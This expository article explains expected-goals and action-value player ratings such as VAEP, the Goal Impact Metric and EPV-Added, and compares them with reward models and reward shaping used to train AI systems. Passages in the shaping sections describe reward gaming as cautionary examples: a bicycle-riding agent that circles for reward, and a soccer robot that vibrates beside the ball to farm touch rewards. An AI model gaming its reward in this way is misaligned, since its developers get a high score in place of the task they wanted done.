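# What expected-value player ratings in professional sports show about learned evaluators

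## How a player comes to be rated by a predictive model

Expected-value player ratings compare what an athlete achieved with a predictive model's estimate of the usual result in the same situation. They are common in soccer, ice hockey and basketball. Analysts fit the model to records of past play. Given a description of a shot, a pass or a moment of a game, the model returns the probability of a goal or the number of points that usually follow. Analysts then use this output as a score for a player or a team. Any model fitted to data and used in this way is a *learned evaluator*. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also use learned evaluators to grade what those systems produce.

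Expected-value ratings exist because goals alone are a poor basis for judging players. A soccer match averages two or three goals (Bajons and Kook 2025, *Rethinking player evaluation in sports*), and whether a shot goes in depends heavily on where the shooter stands and who is in the way. Yet a tap-in from a yard out and a strike from thirty yards count the same. Goal counts are also noisy. In Europe's five biggest leagues, only 9% of players who shoot take more than 50 shots in a season, and they convert about 11% of them (Davis and Robberechts 2024, *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability*). At that rate, fifty shots produce five or six goals, so a single deflection can change the total by nearly a fifth.

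### Expected goals

The usual remedy is *expected goals*, or xG, the predicted probability that a shot becomes a goal. Analysts collect many thousands of past shots, describe the circumstances of each, label it 1 if it went in and 0 if not, and train a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) to tell the goals from the rest. Bajons and Kook used 45,197 shots from the 2015/16 season, of which 4,308 were goals. They calculated the distance to the centre of the goal, the angle between the shot and the two posts, and the distances to the defenders and the goalkeeper from the players' recorded positions. They also had data on the body part used and the type of shot.

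The simplest classifier in use is logistic regression, which gives each circumstance a weight and adds them up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁ × distance + w₂ × angle + w₃ × header + …

Here p is the xG of the shot, and "header" is 1 for a header and 0 for a kick. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded goals and misses most probable. If the right-hand side is 0, the probability is one half, and if it is −2, the probability is about 0.12. Newer models instead use neural networks or large sets of decision trees, which allow the effect of one circumstance to depend on another.

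An xG model should have good *calibration*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of shots with an xG of 0.3 should go in. Analysts also check how well a model separates goals from misses, because a model that gave every shot in the 2015/16 data the same value of 0.095 would match the overall scoring rate but would not distinguish a tap-in from a long shot.

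Richard Pollard and Charles Reep, a former accountant and air force officer who had recorded matches with pen and notepad since 1950, built one of the earliest models of this kind. Pollard and Reep (1997), in *Measuring the effectiveness of playing strategies at soccer*, divided matches into team possessions and gave each a "yield", the probability of scoring from it minus the probability of conceding. Their logistic regression for shots, which fed into this work, accounted for distance, angle, whether the player shot first time, whether a defender stood within a yard and whether the chance came from a set play, according to Get Goalside's *Analytics is older than you think* (2021). Few people noticed the work, possibly because hardly anyone had enough data to use the method. Many accounts instead date the start of expected goals in soccer to a 2012 blog post by Sam Green, an analyst at the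 data company Opta.

The idea arose separately in hockey. In 2004 Alan Ryder, an actuary by training, proposed a measure of shot quality for the National Hockey League (NHL) under the motto "Not all shots on goal are created equal". *Expected by Whom?* (Noel, 2025) reports that he used shots from the 2002–03 season and considered their distance, their type and whether they were rebounds. He was interested partly in apportioning credit. *Alan Ryder* (Lyons, 2020) quotes a passage in which he wrote that such a measure would show more clearly what the goaltender and the defence each contribute.

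Brian Macdonald brought the term "expected goals" to a wider hockey audience in 2012. His "expected goals" paper of that year used a team's goals, shots, hits and face-offs in its odd-numbered games to predict its scoring rate in the even-numbered ones, as he explains in Arctic Ice Hockey's *Expected Goals Building on Fenwick and Corsi*. The shot-by-shot model that the term now suggests appeared in a second paper, *Evaluating NHL Goalies, Skaters, and Teams Using Weighted Shots*, in which Macdonald, Lennon and Sturdivant (2012) fitted a logistic regression to three seasons of NHL shots. The inputs included distance, angle, shot type, rebounds, the number of players on each side and how long the shooter had been on the ice. The odds of a goal were 1.44 times as high when the shooting team had five skaters against four as at full strength.

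### From a shot to a player

To rate a player, an analyst adds up the xG of the player's shots and subtracts the sum from the goals. The result is *goals above expectation*, or GAX:

GAX = Σ (Gᵢ − xGᵢ)

where Gᵢ is 1 if shot i was a goal and 0 if it was not. Take a forward who has these five invented shots in a match:

| Shot | xG | Result | Result minus xG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close range, open goal partly blocked | 0.45 | miss | −0.45 |
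| Alone against the goalkeeper | 0.34 | goal | +0.66 |
| Header from a cross | 0.15 | goal | +0.85 |
| Edge of the penalty area | 0.08 | miss | −0.08 |
| Long range | 0.03 | miss | −0.03 |
| **Total** | **1.05** | **2 goals** | **+0.95** |

The forward scored two goals from chances worth 1.05, so GAX is +0.95. If the five shots are independent, an average finisher would score at least twice from them about 28% of the time, so one such match is very weak evidence of skill. Davis and Robberechts consider GAX a poor measure of finishing even over a season.

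Over longer periods, players rank differently by goals than by expected goals. Macdonald and colleagues found that Ilya Kovalchuk scored 67 goals at five-on-five over three seasons from shots with a total of 39 expected goals, which tied for the largest surplus in the league. Corey Perry had the highest total of expected goals, 65, and scored 63. Because GAX is goals minus expected goals, it credits Kovalchuk for scoring more from his chances but gives Perry no credit for getting into better positions.

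Basketball needs a version in points, because a shot there is worth two or three. A three-pointer that goes in 40% of the time brings 1.2 points on average, and a two-pointer needs a 60% chance to match it. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) describes a possession from a 2013 National Basketball Association (NBA) game in which Mario Chalmers of Miami missed a three-pointer. A model that tracked the positions of all ten players valued the possession at about 1.0 points when it began and at 1.276 when Chalmers released the ball, which implies a 42.5% chance of making the shot. This model is a *value function*, meaning that it predicts the eventual result from the current state of play. Analysts can also use it to credit players for passes and other actions that change the value.

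Rating a shooter requires an estimate of what an ordinary player would score. Todd Whitehead of the data company Synergy Sports describes a shot-quality score that estimates how often a league-average shooter would make each shot and converts that estimate to points, from roughly 0 for a half-court heave to 2 for an open dunk, with an average of 1.00. A player who scores 12 points from ten average shots is two points above expectation. *Expected Points Above Average* (Williams, Schliep and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 2.6 million NBA shots to estimate where players shoot from and how accurate they are in each region of the court, then compares each player with an average team taking the same number of shots. The resulting rating therefore credits a player for choosing good shots, whereas GAX takes the shots as given.

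### What the ratings are for

Davis and Robberechts distinguish three uses of these numbers, each requiring something different from the model: smoothing a team's results, putting chances in context and measuring a player's skill.

When expected goals (xG) are used to smooth out luck, only the totals have to be right. A team that wins 1–0 while its opponents have chances worth 2.4 goals has probably been lucky, and over a run of matches its xG is a steadier measure of the chances it creates than its goals are. A model with no information about defenders can still work for this purpose, provided that crowded and open shots roughly balance out over the season.

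Describing a single chance is harder, because errors no longer cancel and leaving out an input can give badly misleading results. *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (Terner and Franks, 2020) gives an example from more than 115,000 NBA shots. Within every region of the court, players make more of their shots when the nearest defender is further away. But when the model leaves out the region, players appear to shoot slightly better with a defender close by, probably because defenders crowd players near the basket, where shots are easiest.

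Skill is the most demanding of the three. GAX measures finishing only if xG represents how often an average player would score from the same chance, because anything else the model leaves out ends up in the difference between goals and xG, and the player gets the credit or blame. For the same reason, the model must also exclude the shooter's identity. Noel added the past record of shooters and goaltenders to an NHL model and improved its predictions by up to 5%. This helps with forecasting goals but can make the model worse for measuring skill, because subtracting a prediction that already accounts for a player's shooting ability removes much of the skill the analyst wanted to find.

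*Corsi*, an older hockey rating, doesn't require a model of individual shots. It is the count or share of all shot attempts, including missed and blocked shots, and analysts use it as a proxy for control of play. Macdonald (2012) notes in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* that there are roughly ten times as many shots as goals, so estimates that use shot attempts have smaller margins of error than those that use only goals.

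A *plus-minus rating* starts with the goals or points a team scores while a player is on the ice or court, minus those it concedes in that time. Strong teammates can raise a weak player's rating, so adjusted versions use a regression over many stretches of play to estimate each player's separate contribution.

Clubs, recruiters and broadcasters all use statistics like these. Bajons and Kook write that analytics plays a key role in recruitment, since a club that measures skill accurately can find players whom others undervalue. In basketball, the researchers who wrote a 2014 paper on shot quality founded Second Spectrum, a company that supplied data to the Los Angeles Clippers and six other NBA teams, according to USC Viterbi's *Who's the Best Shooter in the NBA?* For the 2025–26 season, the NBA and Amazon's cloud-computing business announced a "Shot Difficulty" statistic for live broadcasts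 and the league's app. It draws on cameras that follow 29 points on each player's body, according to Sports Video Group's *NBA Nets Cloud and AI Deal With AWS* (2025), and uses positioning, defensive pressure and other variables to estimate the chance that a shot goes in. The sports-media site Awful Announcing notes that the new statistics build on concepts that teams already use to develop strategy.

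### The corresponding tools in AI

Developers of AI systems have a similar difficulty. Whether an answer to a medical question or a long piece of software was really good may become clear only much later, if at all, and people cannot read everything that a system writes. So developers train a *reward model*, a model that scores an AI system's outputs, and use the scores to train the system or to choose among its answers. A common method is to show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, and training adjusts the model until the difference between the two numbers predicts the preference:

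log(probability that people prefer A / probability that people prefer B) = score of A − score of B

This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it is familiar in sport. Baumer and colleagues use it to rate tennis players from their results between 2014 and 2018. Roger Federer is rated 1.136 and Rafael Nadal −0.062, and the difference of 1.198 corresponds to a 77% chance of Federer beating Nadal.

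A *judge model* does the same job without special training on preferences. It is a language model, a program that reads and produces text, which a developer asks to grade another model's output, often against written criteria. The system being evaluated has a *policy*, the explicit or learned rule by which it chooses its actions. An athlete has one too. A winger who always cuts inside to shoot is following a policy, perhaps without ever having put it into words. When developers train an AI system against a reward model, they change its policy so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

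Models that rate players and models that score AI systems are worth comparing because each supplies a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure and reward in place of the real goal, and each depends on past behaviour that may change once the rewards arrive. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone uses it to steer people or systems. Sport is a good place to look for this effect because leagues record goals and wins whatever the model predicted, so researchers can check the ratings against real results over many seasons. For an AI system's answers, there is often no such record. AI research, however, allows experiments that no league would permit, such as training the same system repeatedly against a flawed score to find out when its real performance starts to fall. The pressure to improve the score also differs considerably. A training run may adjust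 a policy thousands of times solely to raise its score, while a footballer with a poor expected-goals (xG) record still has to work with a coach and teammates to win matches.

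## Theory: what an action-value rating computes

Expected goals (xG) models value only shots. To rate passes, dribbles and tackles as well, analysts compare a value function's predictions before and after an action and credit the player with the difference, called the *action value*. For example, a pass that raises a team's chance of scoring from 2% to 5% is worth 0.03 goals.

### Three constructions

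In soccer, Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2019), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, introduced VAEP, short for "Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities". They treat a match as a sequence of on-the-ball actions, each with a type, a player, a start and end location and a result. After every action, one classifier estimates the probability that the team in possession will score within the next ten actions, and another estimates the probability that it will concede. Both learn from past matches, in which each moment has the label 1 if the goal in question came within ten actions and 0 if it did not. The inputs describe the last three actions, the time and the score. The value of an action to the player's team is the rise in the probability of scoring minus the rise in the probability of conceding:

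V = (P_score after − P_score before) − (P_concede after − P_concede before)

Suppose a defender's clearance leaves the chance of scoring at 0.01 but cuts the chance of conceding from 0.06 to 0.02. The clearance is worth +0.04. It is also worth −0.04 to the opponents, because one team's chance of conceding is the other's chance of scoring. To rate a player, Decroos and colleagues add up these values and scale the total to a full match:

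rating = (90 / minutes played) × ΣV

The method was applied to 11,565 league matches in seven countries. The classifier needed to be well calibrated because an error of one percentage point can be as large as the value of a pass. No record exists of an action's true value, so researchers test the ratings indirectly, by checking whether they predict later results.

The *Goal Impact Metric* in hockey comes from Liu and Schulte (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation*. They trained a neural network on about 3.4 million events from the 2015–16 NHL season. The network estimates a *Q-function*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. A Q-function gives the expected result of taking action a in state s. Here the result is the next goal:

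Q(s, a) = probability that the team scores the next goal

The network also estimates the probabilities that the opponents score next and that nobody scores before the game ends. Its inputs include the puck's position and velocity, the time left, the score, the number of players on each side and up to ten steps of the current spell of possession. The impact of an action is the difference between successive Q-values, and a player's rating is the sum of these impacts:

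impact of action t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Liu and Schulte chose to predict the next goal rather than the final result because a player whose team leads by two goals with a minute left can hardly change who wins, yet should still play well. This choice also credits defending, since a blocked shot makes the opponents less likely to score next. Taylor Hall came top in their ranking with 26 goals, while Patrick Kane, who scored 46, came twelfth. To explain Hall's rank, they point to his exceptionally high number of passes.

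Basketball has finer data. Cervone, D'Amour and colleagues (2014), in *A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes*, used cameras that recorded the positions of the ball and all ten players 25 times a second. From these they estimated *expected possession value*, or EPV:

EPV(t) = expected points from this possession, given everything recorded up to time t

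The expected possession value (EPV) model forecasts in detail how players will move and when the ball handler will pass, shoot or lose the ball, and combines this with a coarser description of the play that follows. In one Miami possession from November 2013, EPV was about 1 point when Norris Cole brought the ball up. It rose to 1.34 when he reached the front of the basket, then fell to 0.77 as he dribbled past without shooting. It returned to 1.00 when he passed to Rashard Lewis and reached 1.62 when LeBron James went up for a layup.

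These rises and falls cannot serve as ratings on their own, because the EPV model includes the identity of the ball handler. The forecast already allows for James's ability when he receives the ball, so over many possessions his gains and losses average out to zero. (Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.) Cervone and colleagues therefore compare each player with a league-average one:

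EPV-Added = (1 / games played) × Σ (EPV at the end of a touch − EPV at its start if an average player had the ball)

A touch is one continuous period in which the player has the ball. In 2013–14, Kevin Durant had the highest rating in the league, 3.26 points per game, and Rudy Gay had the lowest of 286 players, −2.59.

| | VAEP (soccer) | Goal Impact Metric (hockey) | EPV-Added (basketball) |
|---|---|---|---|
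| Prediction | Chance of scoring minus chance of conceding | Chance of scoring the next goal | Points from the possession |
| Horizon | Ten actions | The next goal or the end of the game | The end of the possession |
| Data | Actions on the ball | Events around the puck | Positions of the ball and all ten players |
| Starting point for credit | Value before the action | Q-value of the previous action | Value for an average player in the same situation |

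### How the credits add up

In an invented soccer possession, the chance of scoring starts at 0.02, then moves to 0.05, 0.04 and 0.12 before the possession ends in a goal, which counts as 1.00. For simplicity, this example leaves out the chance of conceding.

| Action | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-back passes to a midfielder | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| Midfielder passes sideways to a winger | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
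| Winger crosses to the striker | 0.04 | 0.12 | +0.08 |
| Striker scores | 0.12 | 1.00 | +0.88 |
| **Whole possession** | **0.02** | **1.00** | **+0.98** |

The credits sum to the total change because each value in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(0.05 − 0.02) + (0.04 − 0.05) + (0.12 − 0.04) + (1.00 − 0.12) = 1.00 − 0.02

The players' credits would add up to the team's result with any intermediate values, including those from a badly fitted model. Errors in the value function change how the players share the credit but not the total, so a matching total is not evidence in favour of a rating.

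The striker receives 0.88 of the 0.98, and the winger would need eleven crosses of the same quality to match it. The imbalance shrinks over many shots, because each miss lowers the striker's total by 0.12. An average finisher, who scores from this position 12% of the time, gains 0.88 for each goal and loses 0.12 for each miss, so the shots add zero on average. Over a few matches, however, forwards' ratings depend heavily on whether their shots happened to go in.

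Now suppose the midfielder passes back to the centre-back, which lowers the team's chance from 0.05 to 0.03. The centre-back returns the ball and, if nobody else has moved, the chance is 0.05 again. The exchange lowers the midfielder's rating by 0.02 and raises the centre-back's by 0.02. After ten such exchanges, the midfielder is down by 0.20 and the centre-back is up by 0.20, although neither has helped or harmed the team.

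An analyst who thinks it unfair to punish a safe pass might count only positive contributions. The midfielder's loss then disappears while the centre-back's gain remains. Ten exchanges give the team 0.20 goals of credit, more than the first three passes in the table combined, even though the ball ends up where it started. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

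Opposing players' ratings can also both rise without either team being better off, even if the analyst keeps the negative values. Suppose a winger's dribble raises the team's chance of scoring by 0.03 and an opponent's tackle brings it back down. In VAEP, the winger and the tackler each earn 0.03. The credits cancel only if the analyst counts the tackle as a loss to the winger's team, which individual ratings do not do.

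### Choice, execution and luck

In reinforcement learning, these credits have a name: *temporal-difference errors*. A learning system predicts how much reward it will receive from a state s, takes an action, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and compares the result with its prediction:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V is the value function, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose there is no discount (γ = 1), a goal earns a reward of 1, and the value is 0 once play has stopped. The striker's error is then 1 + 0 − 0.12 = 0.88, as in the table. A positive error means things went better than predicted.

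The connection is especially close in hockey. Liu and Schulte train their network by making this quantity as small as possible on average:

(goal + Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))²

Here "goal" is 1 if the team has just scored and 0 otherwise. Apart from that term, the expression inside the brackets is the impact of the next action. So the network is trained to shrink the same differences that Liu and Schulte later add up to rate players. With a perfect fit, the errors in each situation would average zero across the league. A player's total would then reflect luck and how that player's actions differed from the usual ones.

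Reinforcement learning also has a measure of how good a choice was before anyone knows how it turned out. This is the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the average value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The striker's position is worth 0.12, averaged over the shots and passes that players make from there. Suppose 15% of shots from there go in. Shooting then has an advantage of 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03. The temporal-difference error is +0.88 after a goal and −0.12 after a miss, so its average is also (0.15 × 0.88) − (0.85 × 0.12) = 0.03. Each credit is therefore a very noisy measurement of an advantage. The striker's 0.88 is made up of 0.03 for deciding to shoot and 0.85 for scoring, and the 0.85 is the shot's contribution to goals above expectation (GAX).

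Developers of AI systems use the same idea. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites work that shapes rewards with the probability of future success. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can work this way.

In *Valuing Players Over Time*, Mendes-Neves, Meireles and Mendes-Moreira (2022) try to separate a player's choices from their execution by fitting two versions of VAEP. The outcome-aware version has inputs for whether the action succeeded, the distance and angle to the goal from where it ended, and how close a shot came to the post or the bar. The intent version leaves these out. A clever through ball that a defender barely intercepts can therefore earn a good intent rating and a poor outcome-aware one. In the shooting example, an ideal intent rating would give the striker 0.03 whether or not the ball went in.

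The intent version removes much of the luck from a rating, but it also removes skill at carrying out a good decision, which a club looking for a striker will want to measure. Intention is also hard to infer from match records, which show where a pass went but not where the player meant it to go. The values can't be compared directly with those of Decroos and colleagues, because the method differs in other ways. Mendes-Neves and colleagues predict a single number between −1 and 1 that depends on how soon a goal follows, and they compare each value with the one two actions earlier, because the records often split one incident into a pair of actions.

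### The potential-based shaping theorem

A learning system that receives a reward only when it scores may take a very long time to learn anything, so developers add small rewards for progress. This practice, known as *reward shaping*, can go badly wrong. In a well-known example, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Each new touch earned another reward, so the robot had no need to play soccer. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) attributes the example to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A developer could try to make goals worth much more than touches, but Parr (2024) observes in *Shaping* that such rewards are hard to balance.

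Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and gives an extra reward equal to the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that the best policies with this extra reward are exactly the best policies without it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, goes through the proof in a set of lecture slides. Let Q*(s, a) be the most reward that the system can expect after taking action a in state s under the original rules. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q* gives the corresponding equation for the new rules, so that

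new Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action available in a given state, so subtracting it does not change which action is rated highest.

Loops make this more intuitive. Without discounting, the extra rewards along any path add up to the final potential minus the initial one, by the same cancellation as in the table of credits, so a system that returns to where it started gains nothing from them. In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 for every step and receives 100 at the goal. If steps in the right direction earn a bonus of 3, going round in a circle earns more than reaching the goal. If the cyclist also loses 3 for each step back, the loop earns no net bonus. The robot's reward for touching the ball had no matching penalty. If the robot had lost as much on each separation as it gained on each contact, vibrating would have earned it nothing.

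Parr adds that the condition is also necessary, because any extra reward that does not take this form changes the best policy in some task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a later result that, in simple settings, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with Φ as its value function. The ideal potential is the true value function, which makes learning very easy because the reward for each action immediately shows whether it was a mistake. A poor potential can slow learning but does not change the best policy.

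If a value function for soccer is used as a potential, the credits in the worked example are the reward for a goal plus the shaping reward. A team that tried to maximise the sum of these credits, with the opponents' gains counted as losses, would still be trying to win by as many goals as possible, even if the value function were inaccurate.

The guarantee applies to a learner that collects every reward along the way, but not to an individual player, who collects only the credits for his or her own actions. The centre-back can therefore gain 0.20 from ten pointless exchanges while the midfielder loses credit. Dropping the negative values removes the guarantee for the team too, because a loop then earns a positive reward.

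### Average play and average players

VAEP estimates how often past teams scored after similar actions, so its value for an action assumes that play continues as usual. Liu and Schulte say that they solve a prediction problem, not a control problem. Their Q-values describe what tends to happen when NHL players play as they usually do, which may differ from what would happen if they played as well as possible. Such a model may undervalue the passes that a team with an unusual style depends on.

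VAEP also has no input for who receives the ball. A pass to an unmarked winger gets the same credit whether the winger is the best in the league or a teenager making a debut. The EPV model includes player identities, so in the Miami possession it gives a shot by James a higher value than one by Cole, even though James is much further from the basket.

But EPV-Added compares each player with an average player, who is hard to define. Cervone and colleagues average the tendencies of 461 players with very different roles. The league lists both James and Steve Novak as small forwards, for instance, but at the time of the study Novak had not made a layup since 2012. Cervone and colleagues call the average player "completely hypothetical", and the method has to place this player in every situation that a real one faced. They suggest that comparing two players with similar roles may be more useful,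 and they warn against reading EPV-Added as a ranking of the best and worst players in the league.

A player's rating also depends on whether it is averaged per touch or per game. DeAndre Jordan, a centre, received the ball only right next to the basket, where his height gave him a large advantage. Averaging per touch would overrate players like him, so Cervone and colleagues divide by games, which favours players who handle the ball often.

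### Average value and marginal value

Suppose a team's three-pointers from the corner average more points than its other shots. If the team takes more of them, defenders will work harder to stop them, and the shooters will have to accept worse chances. Terner and Franks trace this idea to the basketball analyst Dean Oliver, whose "skill curve" describes how players become less efficient as they take more shots.

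*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) works through a simplified case in which corner threes bring the same average return as other shots when they make up half of the team's shots. The best share is only a quarter, because at that point one more corner three adds as much as one more shot of another kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corner three returns 1.5 − p points on average, where p is the share of shots taken from the corner, and every other shot returns 1 point. The average returns are equal when p is 1/2. One additional corner three adds 1.5 − 2p points, allowing for its effect on the other corner threes, and this equals 1 when p is 1/4.

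| Share of corner threes | Average value of a corner three | Value of one more | Team's points per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.063 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.000 |

When corner threes make up 25% of a team's shots, the average corner three is still worth a quarter of a point more than any other shot, but the team would score less by taking more of them. If it keeps adding them until their average value falls to that of its other shots, it scores no more than it would without them. Action-value ratings contain only averages, so they cannot show when a team should stop. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* points out that studies comparing the average returns of different options cannot show whether a team has chosen well either.

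*The price of anarchy in basketball* (2009) compares choosing plays to choosing routes in traffic. Drivers who each take the fastest road can slow everyone down, and a team that always takes the best available shot may score less over a whole game. The "price of anarchy" is the gap between the result of these individually sensible choices and the best possible result. The same reasoning might explain why some teams seem to improve when their star is injured. The paper describes its case as a plausibility argument without hard statistical evidence. A team that knew its skill curves could calculate the best mix of plays, but the paper offers no reliable way to estimate them from a single season.

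### Credit away from the ball

VAEP draws on records of what happens on the ball, but players spend over 98% of their time on the pitch away from it, according to *Forecasting Events in Soccer Matches Through Language* (Mendes-Neves, Meireles and Mendes-Moreira, 2024). If a forward's run pulls two defenders out of position and a teammate passes into the empty space, VAEP credits the pass but not the run.

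The EPV model uses the positions of all the players, but EPV-Added credits only the player with the ball. Terner and Franks explain that it omits the value of screens, in which a player blocks a defender's path, and of runs that draw defenders away. During the Miami possession, Ray Allen stood in the right corner and was consistently one of the most valuable options for a pass. He raised the expected value of the possession without touching the ball. Adjusted plus-minus ratings capture such contributions indirectly, since they depend on how the score changes while a player is on the court, but they do not show what the player did.

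Defending is harder still to rate, because good defenders prevent things from happening. Terner and Franks describe a study in which opponents attempted 10% fewer shots near the basket when Dwight Howard was on the court. Shots not taken leave no event in the data to credit to Howard. Even when a defensive action is recorded, the data contain little about its context. Mendes-Neves and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their 2022 models misvalue tackles and interceptions.

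### An attempt to value all 22 players

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives every player on the pitch an action value at every moment. The paper uses tracking data from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League. In this method, attackers without the ball can move in eight directions or stand still. The player with the ball can pass, play a through pass, cross, dribble or shoot, and defenders can move, stand still or make a defensive action such as a tackle.

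Ide and colleagues start from the *Markov perfect equilibrium*, a concept from game theory. It is a set of strategies in which each player's choice depends only on the current state of the game and no player could do better by changing strategy alone. They estimate what follows each action from what the players in the data did next, without calculating such an equilibrium. Their values, like those of VAEP, therefore describe usual behaviour and not the best response to it.

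The method predicts three separate totals and combines them with fixed weights:

Q = 1.0 × shot value − 0.5 × cost of losing the ball + 0.2 × time with the ball in the attacking third

This is the formula for attackers, and "cost of losing the ball" applies when a possession ends without a shot and outside the attacking third. Ide and colleagues chose the weights by judgement. In one example, raising the last weight from 0.2 to 1.0 changed an attacker's highest-valued move from backwards and right to forwards and right.

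The reward for time in the attacking third has the same weakness as the soccer robot's reward for touching the ball. The model works in steps of a tenth of a second, so one second in the attacking third adds 2.0 to each attacker's total, more than any single shot can. A system trained to maximise this total could learn to keep the ball near the goal and never shoot. Ide and colleagues use the values only to assess human players, not to train a system, but the flaw could still distort the ratings.

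The main result concerns attackers without the ball. An earlier method that valued each player independently rated running forwards as the best option in 99.21% of situations, which is clearly poor advice. With the new method, the most common direction was rated best in only 17.63%. This spread is more believable, but variety alone does not show that the recommendations are right. The two methods also differ in network design, rewards and training, so the comparison cannot show that the game-theoretic approach caused the improvement.

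The values for defenders are much less reliable. Ide and colleagues caution against treating them as accurate, because the model has no direct information about the shape of the defensive line, the space each defender covers or the passing lanes each defender closes. All eleven defenders also receive the same penalty when the opponents shoot, regardless of who left the shooter unmarked.

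## Simulations: can a rating recover skill that is known in advance?

Nobody knows a footballer's true finishing skill. Match records show whether a shot went in, but not how often the same player, or a different one, would score from it in a hundred attempts. A rating could therefore be wrong for years without anyone being able to tell from match records. A researcher can get round this by inventing players, deciding how good each one is, simulating their shots and goals, and checking whether the rating recovers the chosen skill levels.

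Davis and Robberechts tested goals above expectation (GAX) in simulations where finishing skill was known in advance. They assume that some players finish better than others, and ask why GAX so often fails to identify the better finishers.

### Luck over a season

They began with 43,110 real open-play shots from the 2015/16 season in Europe's five biggest leagues. They fitted a logistic regression to these shots using only the shot's position, its distance and angle, and the part of the body used. They also divided the pitch into squares one metre wide and recorded how often players shot from each. To simulate a season, they sampled up to 150 shots from this map.

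An average finisher scores from each shot with a probability equal to its xG. For a finisher who is α% better than average, every probability rises by the same percentage:

p = (1 + α/100) × xG

With α = 10, for example, a chance worth 0.20 becomes 0.22. Davis and Robberechts then simulated whether each shot went in, using the raised probability, and calculated GAX with the original xG. They repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of skill and number of shots. They set the highest skill level at 25% because Lionel Messi had beaten his xG by about that much over his career, according to an ESPN article.

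| Skill | GAX from 50 shots | GAX from 100 shots | GAX from 150 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.02 ± 1.97 | −0.06 ± 2.78 | 0.01 ± 3.43 |
| 10% better | 0.48 ± 2.03 | 0.93 ± 2.87 | 1.48 ± 3.55 |
| 25% better | 1.22 ± 2.14 | 2.38 ± 3.00 | 3.70 ± 3.73 |

The first number in each cell is the average over the simulated seasons, and the second is the standard deviation, which measures how much GAX varies between seasons by luck alone. A finisher who is 25% better than average gains 2.38 goals from 100 shots, less than the standard deviation of 3.00. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, an average finisher with the same number of shots will end the season with a higher GAX than the better one more than a quarter of the time.

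Several seasons together are only somewhat more informative than one. The 25% better finisher has a 78% chance of beating xG in a 100-shot season, and a 70% chance of doing so in at least four seasons out of five. A player who is 10% better and takes 125 shots a season has a 41.6% chance of beating xG in at least four of five seasons. An average finisher, whose odds are roughly even each year, has about a 19% chance. Since average finishers far outnumber exceptional ones, many players with such a record will have been lucky.

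Taking more shots makes skill easier to detect, but only slowly, because the expected surplus grows in proportion to the number of shots and the standard deviation grows with its square root. Scaling up the simulated figures, the expected surplus of a 25% better finisher reaches two standard deviations after about 600 shots, and that of a 10% better finisher after about 3,500. At 100 shots a season, which few players reach, these totals would take six and 35 seasons, and a player's skill would probably change long before then. *Beyond Expected Goals* (Pipping-Gamón, Feng and Sabin, 2025) found a correlation of only about 0.12 between a player's surplus in one season and the next, using three seasons of English Premier League data. So much noise would help to explain why the correlation is this low.

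Davis and Robberechts then repeated the simulation with the shooting positions of twelve real players. Robert Lewandowski's positions raised a skilled finisher's probability of beating xG by up to 11 percentage points, because a 25% improvement adds 0.10 to a shot with an xG of 0.40 but only 0.01 to one with an xG of 0.04. Two equally skilled finishers can therefore have different expected GAX if one gets better shots, even over an unlimited number of shots.

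A club choosing between two strikers needs to know which would be more likely to score from the same chance. *What If They Took the Shot?* (Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 players and compared every pair on 32 fixed chances. Its model gives each player a personal adjustment to the log-odds of scoring, and pulls that adjustment towards the average when the player has taken few shots. After 300 shots per player, the model's best estimate picked out the better player 81.7% of the time. The true difference exceeded one percentage point in 1,763 comparisons, but the model did not establish with 95% probability which player was better in any of them.

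In a second version, skill also varied with distance, angle and defensive pressure. A more detailed model correctly resolved 169 of 2,299 such comparisons. It also produced confident results for 52 differences of less than a percentage point, which Mahmudlu and colleagues had defined as too small to matter. They ran each version with a single set of random numbers, so the exact counts might change in another run.

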